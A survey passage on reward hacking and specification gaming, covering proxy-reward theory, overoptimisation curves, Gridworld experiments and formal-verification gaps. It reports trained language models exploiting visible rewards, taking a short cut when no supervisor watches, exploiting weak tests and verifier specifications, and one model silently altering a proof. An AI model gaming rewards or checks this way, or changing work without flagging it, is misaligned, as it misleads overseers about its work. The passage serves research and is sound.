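Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it and yet ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. A set of two policies shows why this is needed, since two points always lie on a line. If one reward ranks one policy above the other, any other non-trivial reward must either give the same ranking or reverse it.

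The same paper extends the theory to planners that have the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds to their actions, which is a case of a false φ. Such a planner can also rank two policies in the wrong order, and this possibility is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward in a finite set of policies don't guarantee a safe model.

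Skalse and colleagues' theorem establishes that at least one switch between policies raises the proxy and lowers the benefit. It doesn't show how likely training is to make that switch, or how much benefit would be lost. Under the theorem's definition, a proxy that misranks two policies by a millionth of a point is as hackable as one that leads to disaster.

The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy score and a very high benefit is enough to make a pair hackable. Training may be very unlikely to produce such a policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but also that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second claim is too strong, because the theorem shows only that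 optimising such rewards is not guaranteed to be safe.

### Objectives that leave something out

Predicting the size of the loss requires stronger assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective leaves out at least one of them. More of each attribute is always better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. For example, if a robot vacuum's objective covers only the living room, any battery charge it uses there is unavailable for the bedroom.

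"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of these four values. The paper represents limits on attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the values add up to no more than 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

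Suppose the system starts with 5 of each of the four attributes, which is the best possible split and gives a utility of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. If the system had started with 2 of each attribute, the same end point would have raised utility from 8 to 14.1.

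In that calculation, the loss stops growing when the neglected attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds in which they can fall much further. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. This tends to hold when extra amounts of an attribute are worth less and less, or require giving up more and more of the others. If some neglected attribute can also fall far enough, a robot that keeps increasing its objective towards the maximum will eventually push utility below any given level. The result holds whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as at least one is missing, and for every method of optimisation.

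Skalse and colleagues showed only that a bad switch exists, whereas this theorem proves that optimisation will lead to a bad outcome, under assumptions that many systems don't meet. For example, a household vacuum has a small battery and can do only so much damage. The loss also disappears in the model if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

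Designers usually choose a measure because it looks right for the behaviour they have in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this habit. Their *base policy* represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

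One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five settings they tried. The table gives the true reward in each, with the median of five training runs in the last column. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

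| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model trained on learned preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering grid puzzle | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Several of these five settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the result of five out of five is not an estimate of how often proxies fail. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

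Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much a correlation can guarantee. With the gains in average reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the base policy divide their time among states and actions. If the correlation is a strong 0.9 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is 99, and the proxy reward has to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward.

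The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something the base policy never did. In the vacuum example, the base policy never dumps, so the gross and net rewards are equal at every step and *r* is 1. The loop still lowers the net score from 10 to 1.

Whether something counts as hacking under this definition depends on the base policy. Suppose the true reward is higher when there are fewer dirt-steps, and the base policy is to clean in the last ten steps. The gross measure correlates with a cleaner floor under that policy, so it qualifies as a proxy. But the loop results in 504 dirt-steps, fewer than the base policy's 945, so it doesn't count as reward hacking, even though the robot spends most of its time recycling dirt.

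### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward before the benefit starts to fall. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Collecting enough human judgements to track the true score would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" stand-in for people and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements.

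They optimised the answers of GPT-3 models against these proxies in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far the output had moved from where it began, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold scores fitted these curves:

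best-of-n: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these return points, optimised answers have a lower gold score than unoptimised ones.

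Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparison data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

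Well-behaved regressional noise can't explain the downturn, because the gold score would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a proxy model might learn to reward length and keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps.

The 2022 experiment used a model as its gold standard, so it couldn't detect a gap between that model's judgements and what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues, who also used a larger reward model as the truth, found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

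The same rise and fall has appeared in newer systems. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three exploitable weaknesses. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Because the experiment used tests with known loopholes and tracked training steps instead of *d*, it supports the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves but doesn't test the formulas.

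### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of them, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the puzzles into text for language models to play.

The first test used four existing models, whose instructions described the grid and the available moves but gave no goal. The Boat Race puzzle is a small version of CoastRunners, with a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and a hidden score for progress round the track. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow and averaged 12.7 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged 48.4.

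Some of the failures may have happened because the models weren't told the goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 on the hidden measure, and 22.0 when it was told to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the instructions weren't the main problem, since the Thinking model did far better without being told. Even so, one sentence of instruction closed slightly more than half of the gap between the two models.

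Hidden scores can also be misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward alone. In Boat Race, all four learned to go back and forth over one arrow. The two larger models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with a hidden score of about 50 for full laps. The Qwen3 model that drove laps had earned a visible reward of 24, so the visible reward barely distinguishes driving laps from going back and forth.

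In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a short cut crosses a tile that reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes the penalty. The two smallest models ended with hidden scores near zero. Two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model did better on both, reaching about 40 and 25, but the gap was still about 15 points. The budget ran out before the 14-billion-parameter model had finished training on either puzzle.

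Several attempts to fix the problem failed:

- Giving credit for individual steps, instead of whole attempts, made no difference in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the short cut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two didn't help.
- A small bonus for randomness changed nothing in either puzzle, and a bonus ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

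Çağatan and Zhao write that training on the visible reward fails to improve the hidden score and can make it worse, but their figures show that training raised it considerably from its starting level. Before training, the models' hidden scores were between −23 and −29 in Boat Race and −50 or lower in Absent Supervisor. With the untrained model as the base policy, neither result would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. However, training on the visible reward also created a gap between visible and hidden scores, with no comparable gap in the untrained models.

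Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models fail because they explore too little and settle on an easy reward before they find the safe route. This explanation is plausible for Boat Race, where a lap earns at least as much visible reward as the loop. It is less convincing for Absent Supervisor, where the short cut earns the most visible reward when no supervisor is present, so a model that explored every route would still take it.

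## Why proving that a specification is met does not prove benefit

Training runs and tests cover only the cases somebody tries, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. If engineers prove that a vacuum's controller never opens the container over the floor, training will not produce the dumping loop. Proof is therefore a good defence against a search for loopholes, at least for the property the engineers chose to prove, but it does not show that they chose the right one.

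### No formula for benefit

Proving that satisfying the specification ψ is beneficial would require a formal definition of "beneficial", but Russell and colleagues point out that this notion is "not separately made formal". The specification is the designers' only attempt to write down what they want, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Designers could respond by trying another specification. Suppose ψ requires the vacuum in the small room to collect 91 units of dirt in 100 steps, and the designers add a benefit formula, B, which allows at most 45 dirt-steps. They can now prove that no robot can satisfy both, because a robot that stays within 45 dirt-steps never dumps and so collects only 10 units. They would therefore replace ψ with a specification that implies B, such as "suck on each of the first ten steps and never dump".

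But B can be wrong too. A robot that sweeps one unit per step into the next room also scores 45. A third formula might count the dirt in the whole house but miss the fine dust that the vacuum blows into the air. Each formula can expose mistakes in the one before it but may also be wrong, so however many the designers write, they have to rely on somebody's judgement that the last one is right.

They could try to end the regress by defining B as "whatever the owner would approve of after seeing the results". Although that definition is hard to fault, proving that a particular vacuum satisfies it requires premises about what this owner would approve of. Those premises are claims about the world, so the definition only moves the uncertainty from ψ to φ.

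Extra formulas are still worth writing. An owner can judge B without knowing anything about robots, because B describes a floor. If the designers prove that a long specification implies a short one, people can focus on judging the short one. This helps most when different people wrote the two specifications, because a single author may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

A better reply to the argument is that validity can have strong evidence behind it even though nobody can prove it. The same is true of φ, since no theorem establishes that a real house has no dog, but an engineer can go and look. For ψ, designers can show the owner what a high-scoring vacuum does to a floor, or build a bad vacuum on purpose and see whether it fails ψ. Either check could go badly, so a good result is some evidence of validity. Measurement theorists similarly treat construct validity as a matter of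 accumulated evidence.

### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report spending more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are distributed systems, in which several computers work together as one service, and all three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs.

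| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No rule against carrying out a duplicate request |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier could accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None, despite a specific search |

The 11 bugs in the linking code are cases of a false φ. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could stop a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi's code erased the old copy of its data before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

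Applications generally expect a server like IronFleet's to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the gap and that their notion of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Both sides agreed about what the proof established, and no further proof could settle their disagreement about what users were entitled to expect.

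Two of the three tool bugs could make the verifier pass a program that violated its specification. In that case φ and ψ may both be fine, but there is no valid proof that the program meets its specification.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three research prototypes, hence the zero in the table, whereas mature distributed systems without proofs have many. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The bugs that were found were concentrated at the edges of the proved code, in components that were typically only a few hundred lines long.

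### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway and ran off the end. Two people died and 56 were injured. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft slow down on the ground but is dangerous in the air, so the software had to detect whether the plane had landed. According to *tl;dr*, the software relied on the assumption that the wheels of a plane on the ground turn above a certain speed. The wheels aquaplaned, sliding over the water without turning fast enough, so the software blocked reverse thrust even though the plane was already on the runway. The wind and the crew's flying also contributed to the accident.

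*tl;dr* uses the Warsaw accident to explain the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between the world and the machine. People require something to be true of the world, in this case that a landed plane can brake. The software can only read signals and issue commands, so its specification must refer to things like wheel speed. An assumption about the world connects this specification to the requirement. The braking software met its specification in Warsaw, and a proof of that would have been correct, but the assumption connecting wheel speed to being on the ground was false.

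Failures of this kind seem to be much more common than coding errors. *tl;dr* cites a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to usability problems and poor understanding of requirements.

For AI systems, φ is harder to get right. Russell and colleagues note that engineers can define what counts as correct for ordinary software running on a known machine, but a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings. They suggest proving that the system acts correctly given what it knows. Such a proof is easier to get, but it would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because the software there acted correctly on a misleading wheel speed.

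### Requirements that hold for trivial reasons

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach and reports whether a formula holds throughout. Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum check the requirement "whenever the container is full, the robot eventually returns to its dock". The room has 10 units of dirt and the container holds 20, so the container never fills and the requirement holds, even if the robot cannot dock. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. The requirement holds because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part never comes true.

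A checker can test for this by altering part of the formula. Engineers write the original as

G(full → F docked),

where G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". The checker replaces "F docked" with "false", a condition that can never hold:

G(full → false).

The altered formula requires something impossible whenever the container is full, so it holds only if the container never fills. If the checker accepts this version too, the original result did not depend on docking. The designers don't need to try other replacements, because a system that passes with an impossible requirement in that position would pass with any other requirement there. They can also ask for an example run in which the container fills and the robot docks.

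Passing vacuously isn't always a mistake. A rule about what to do in a fire should hold vacuously in a model without fires. A formula can also be non-vacuous and still wrong. For example, a robot can satisfy a requirement to collect 91 units of dirt only by repeatedly collecting dirt and dumping it.

Chapar's specification bug was close to a vacuous requirement. In a sample application, one user uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". A second user reads the message and, if it says "Uploaded", fetches the photo. The check should have confirmed that the photo wasn't empty, but it tested the message instead. A message that says "Uploaded" can't be empty, so the check would have passed whatever happened to the photo.

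### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, through which test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs of up to 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip.

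Hardly anyone wants a program to crash, so this ψ is unlikely to be wrong, but it is narrow. An image library that decoded every photograph upside down could still satisfy it. Claude's proofs also cover only the code compiled for one type of chip, so they don't apply to the different program that runs on a phone with another type.

Proving that software does its job requires someone to specify the job, and AI systems now write specifications too. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three parts. *Formalisation* chooses the formulas and a mathematical definition of the programming language. *Verification* proves that if the program starts in a state satisfying φ and finishes, the result satisfies ψ. *Validation* covers both the formulas and the language definition. A program that runs for ever vacuously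 satisfies every claim of the form used in verification, because such claims only concern runs that finish. Proving that the program finishes is a separate task.

Errors can enter through the language definition as well as through ψ. An early version of Zhai and colleagues' rules for Python gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2. A proof that used this rule would have been about a language slightly different from Python.

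In one of their experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna had to specify and prove what a short adding program does for an input N. Under two of three sets of instructions, it proved a claim that covered only N ≤ 0. The proofs were correct, but a separate check with sample inputs rejected them. The third set, which included advice on avoiding vacuous claims, led to a claim about every N. On a program that counts even numbers, however, the third set led to a claim restricted to N ≤ 0, while the other two led to acceptable claims. Across 31 programs, Luna passed 19 with the advice and 15 without it, and a DeepSeek model passed 16 with it and 17 without. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

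An AI audit caught defects that a proof checker missed. Zhai and colleagues built 12 pairs of programs with specifications and proofs, each pair containing a sound version and a defective one. All 24 versions passed the proof checker. In one defective version, an added rule skipped the faulty code and asserted the required result. The AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%, and planted defects may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

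Accidental errors in specifications are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. They also found that its scoring breaks down when two specifications express different but defensible readings of the same task. This is to be expected, because a second specification helps only if there is some way to decide which of the two is right, and that requires a further standard.

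Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges a similar error in security software from Cryspen, a company with which Symbolic Software is in dispute. It reports that the formal specification for part of an encryption library computed a different function from the official standard, starting with its first version in August 2024. Nobody noticed because the tools were set to accept without proof that the code matched the specification. Attempting the proof would have exposed the mismatch if the code followed the standard, but the proof would have succeeded if the code contained the same error as the specification.

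Weak specifications are a bigger problem when developers train models to satisfy a verifier, because the specification is then an objective. In training with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, models have learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

### Mathematical statements that miss the problem

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a language in which they write a statement and its proof for a computer to verify. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The misstated version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

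A misstatement that makes a theorem false therefore tends to come to light when someone tries to prove it, but one that makes the theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed. Erdős problem 124 may be an example. It comes from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the open problems Paul Erdős left. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of it in Lean. In a discussion preserved in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that the Lean statement matched a problem Erdős had published. But Erdős had published two versions, and Aristotle proved the easier one, from two obscure 1997 collections. Its proof apparently doesn't settle the harder one, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors.

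Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have missed it. If Erdős did make a slip, the error was already in the printed problem, so comparing the Lean code with that text could not have revealed it.

Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of a result. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

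Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and it treats the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that they are right. That reasoning makes sense for a classification, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that a vacuum's specification is right, because the wrong specification is easy to satisfy.

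A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and a false proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but the false factorisation gives −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without flagging the change and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also found smaller differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The theorem still holds, and the difference matters only to someone who wants to rely on the written argument or reuse that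 estimate.

A faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. Software therefore can't end the regress by certifying, for every possible text, that a formula means what the author meant. But the result doesn't rule out checking individual texts, and a mathematician who knows Lean can still spot the error in the two-line version of Fermat's theorem.

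### A robot that spins at its goal

Designers can test a specification by checking whether it rejects systems they know are bad. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what the disabled part did. *RoboDX* (Dan, 2026) uses a similar method on a benchmark in which coding agents repair faulty robot navigation software. A repair passes if it succeeds in unit tests and 21 hidden simulated missions, and if the robot's path stays the same when the whole simulated world is shifted and rotated.

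In the first test, these checks accepted the correct repair in all 592 trials and rejected all 1,480 wrong repairs. Dan then made a harder test by adding wrong edits to otherwise correct software. The checks accepted 132 of these edits, of which 130 were harmless. The other two left the robot turning on the spot after it reached its goal, in breach of the written requirements. The check for whether the robot had stopped measured only its forward speed, which is zero when a robot spins in place.

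A repair can also pass while leaving a fault in the code. In one task, the robot steered too weakly and lacked a speed cap that should have slowed it in turns. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed the steering but didn't add the cap, and the repair passed because a robot that steers properly completes every mission without the cap. On 50 tasks with two faults each, Opus produced 49 passing repairs, but only 17 removed both faults. Opus wasn't always to blame, since 18 of the 32 remaining faults were settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation.

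The missing cap does no harm as long as the steering works. In the faulty software, weak steering made the robot fail six of the 21 missions with the cap and 16 without it.

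## Health care, social media and chatbots: targets that missed the benefit

A faulty repair to a simulated robot harms nobody, but hospitals, social networks and chatbot companies have used targets with similar faults on millions of people.

### Health care: cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex conditions. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

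*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. The product uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the next year. The health systems wanted to find the patients whom the programme would help most. Using predicted cost to find them assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care and that they also cost the most.

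The researchers obtained medical records and the software's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

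Checking the software's predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because the disparity was in the costs themselves.

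The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation of how many more Black patients the software should have selected. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that no working predictor produced.

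To test the effect of changing the target, they trained three predictors on the same kind of data and varied only the outcome to predict. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
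| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three predictions were highly correlated, and a developer could have defended any of them as a reasonable guide to who would benefit.

Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

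Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer to put a better target into a future version. These figures come from rescoring existing records, so they show who would get a place but not whether those patients would become healthier.

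The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so patients who have trouble seeing a doctor may be sicker than their records show. Whichever measure of sickness the developers use, they are still assuming that the sickest patients benefit most.

A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients this programme identifies. That choice matters more when the target is a proxy. Suppose patients who live far from a clinic are as sick as anyone else but visit less often, so their care costs less. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions and move those patients down the list, but it would not improve the predictions of a model that predicted health.

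### Social media: engagement as a stand-in for value

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts for each user by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranking was supposed to show people posts they would value, so they would keep coming back.

Serious arguments support using engagement as a target. Economists often trust what people choose (*revealed preferences*) over what they say they want (*stated preferences*), because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may tell researchers what they think the researchers hope to hear. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Users also choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may simply reflect a taste for angry accounts. Later studies of YouTube found that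 viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had once suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed a study to separate what users choose from what the ranking adds. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about the emotions in each one and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the comparison feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow, those choices alone could not explain a difference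 between the two feeds.

The engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's anger ratings. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. The political tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

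Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. The defence that engagement ranking gives users what they want therefore has weak support for tweets as a whole and fails for political tweets, at least if one accepts people's survey answers.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want, which could explain why people spend more time with posts they say they don't want. The platform in the model wants to maximise users' well-being but can observe only their engagement. Users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and changes to the platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

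Suppose, for example, that someone opens an app for ten minutes of news about friends, which is worth 10 points to them, and loses 1 point in sleep for every extra minute of scrolling. If the feed keeps them scrolling until they have spent 15 minutes on the app, the visit is worth 5 points. At 19 minutes it is worth 1 point, and at 21 minutes it is worth −1. Once they notice this, they delete the app. A designer who records only minutes sees visits lengthen from 15 to 19 to 21 minutes, and each change looks like an improvement until the figure drops to zero.

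Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in the model, some content changes raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but lower happiness. If the designer adds more news about friends, for example, users may stay longer and be better off. A designer who measures only time spent can't tell which kind of change has taken place.

Milli and colleagues tested what might happen if a platform ranked tweets by users' survey answers instead of engagement. They couldn't change Twitter's software, so they re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed, and they were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement ranking.

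Awkwardly, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets that came from the reader's political opponents or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. A variant broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which made hostile tweets much rarer without increasing users' exposure to their own side. Both feeds drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so neither is a good guide to what a platform could do with its full supply.

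The study observed people at one point in time. They were recruited through an online work platform and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study doesn't establish that the ranking changes anyone's politics in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over up to three months.

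Platforms have begun to make limited use of stated preferences. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can improve retention. That would make sense if some users quit after too many sessions they regret. But users click far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement still dominates the rankings.

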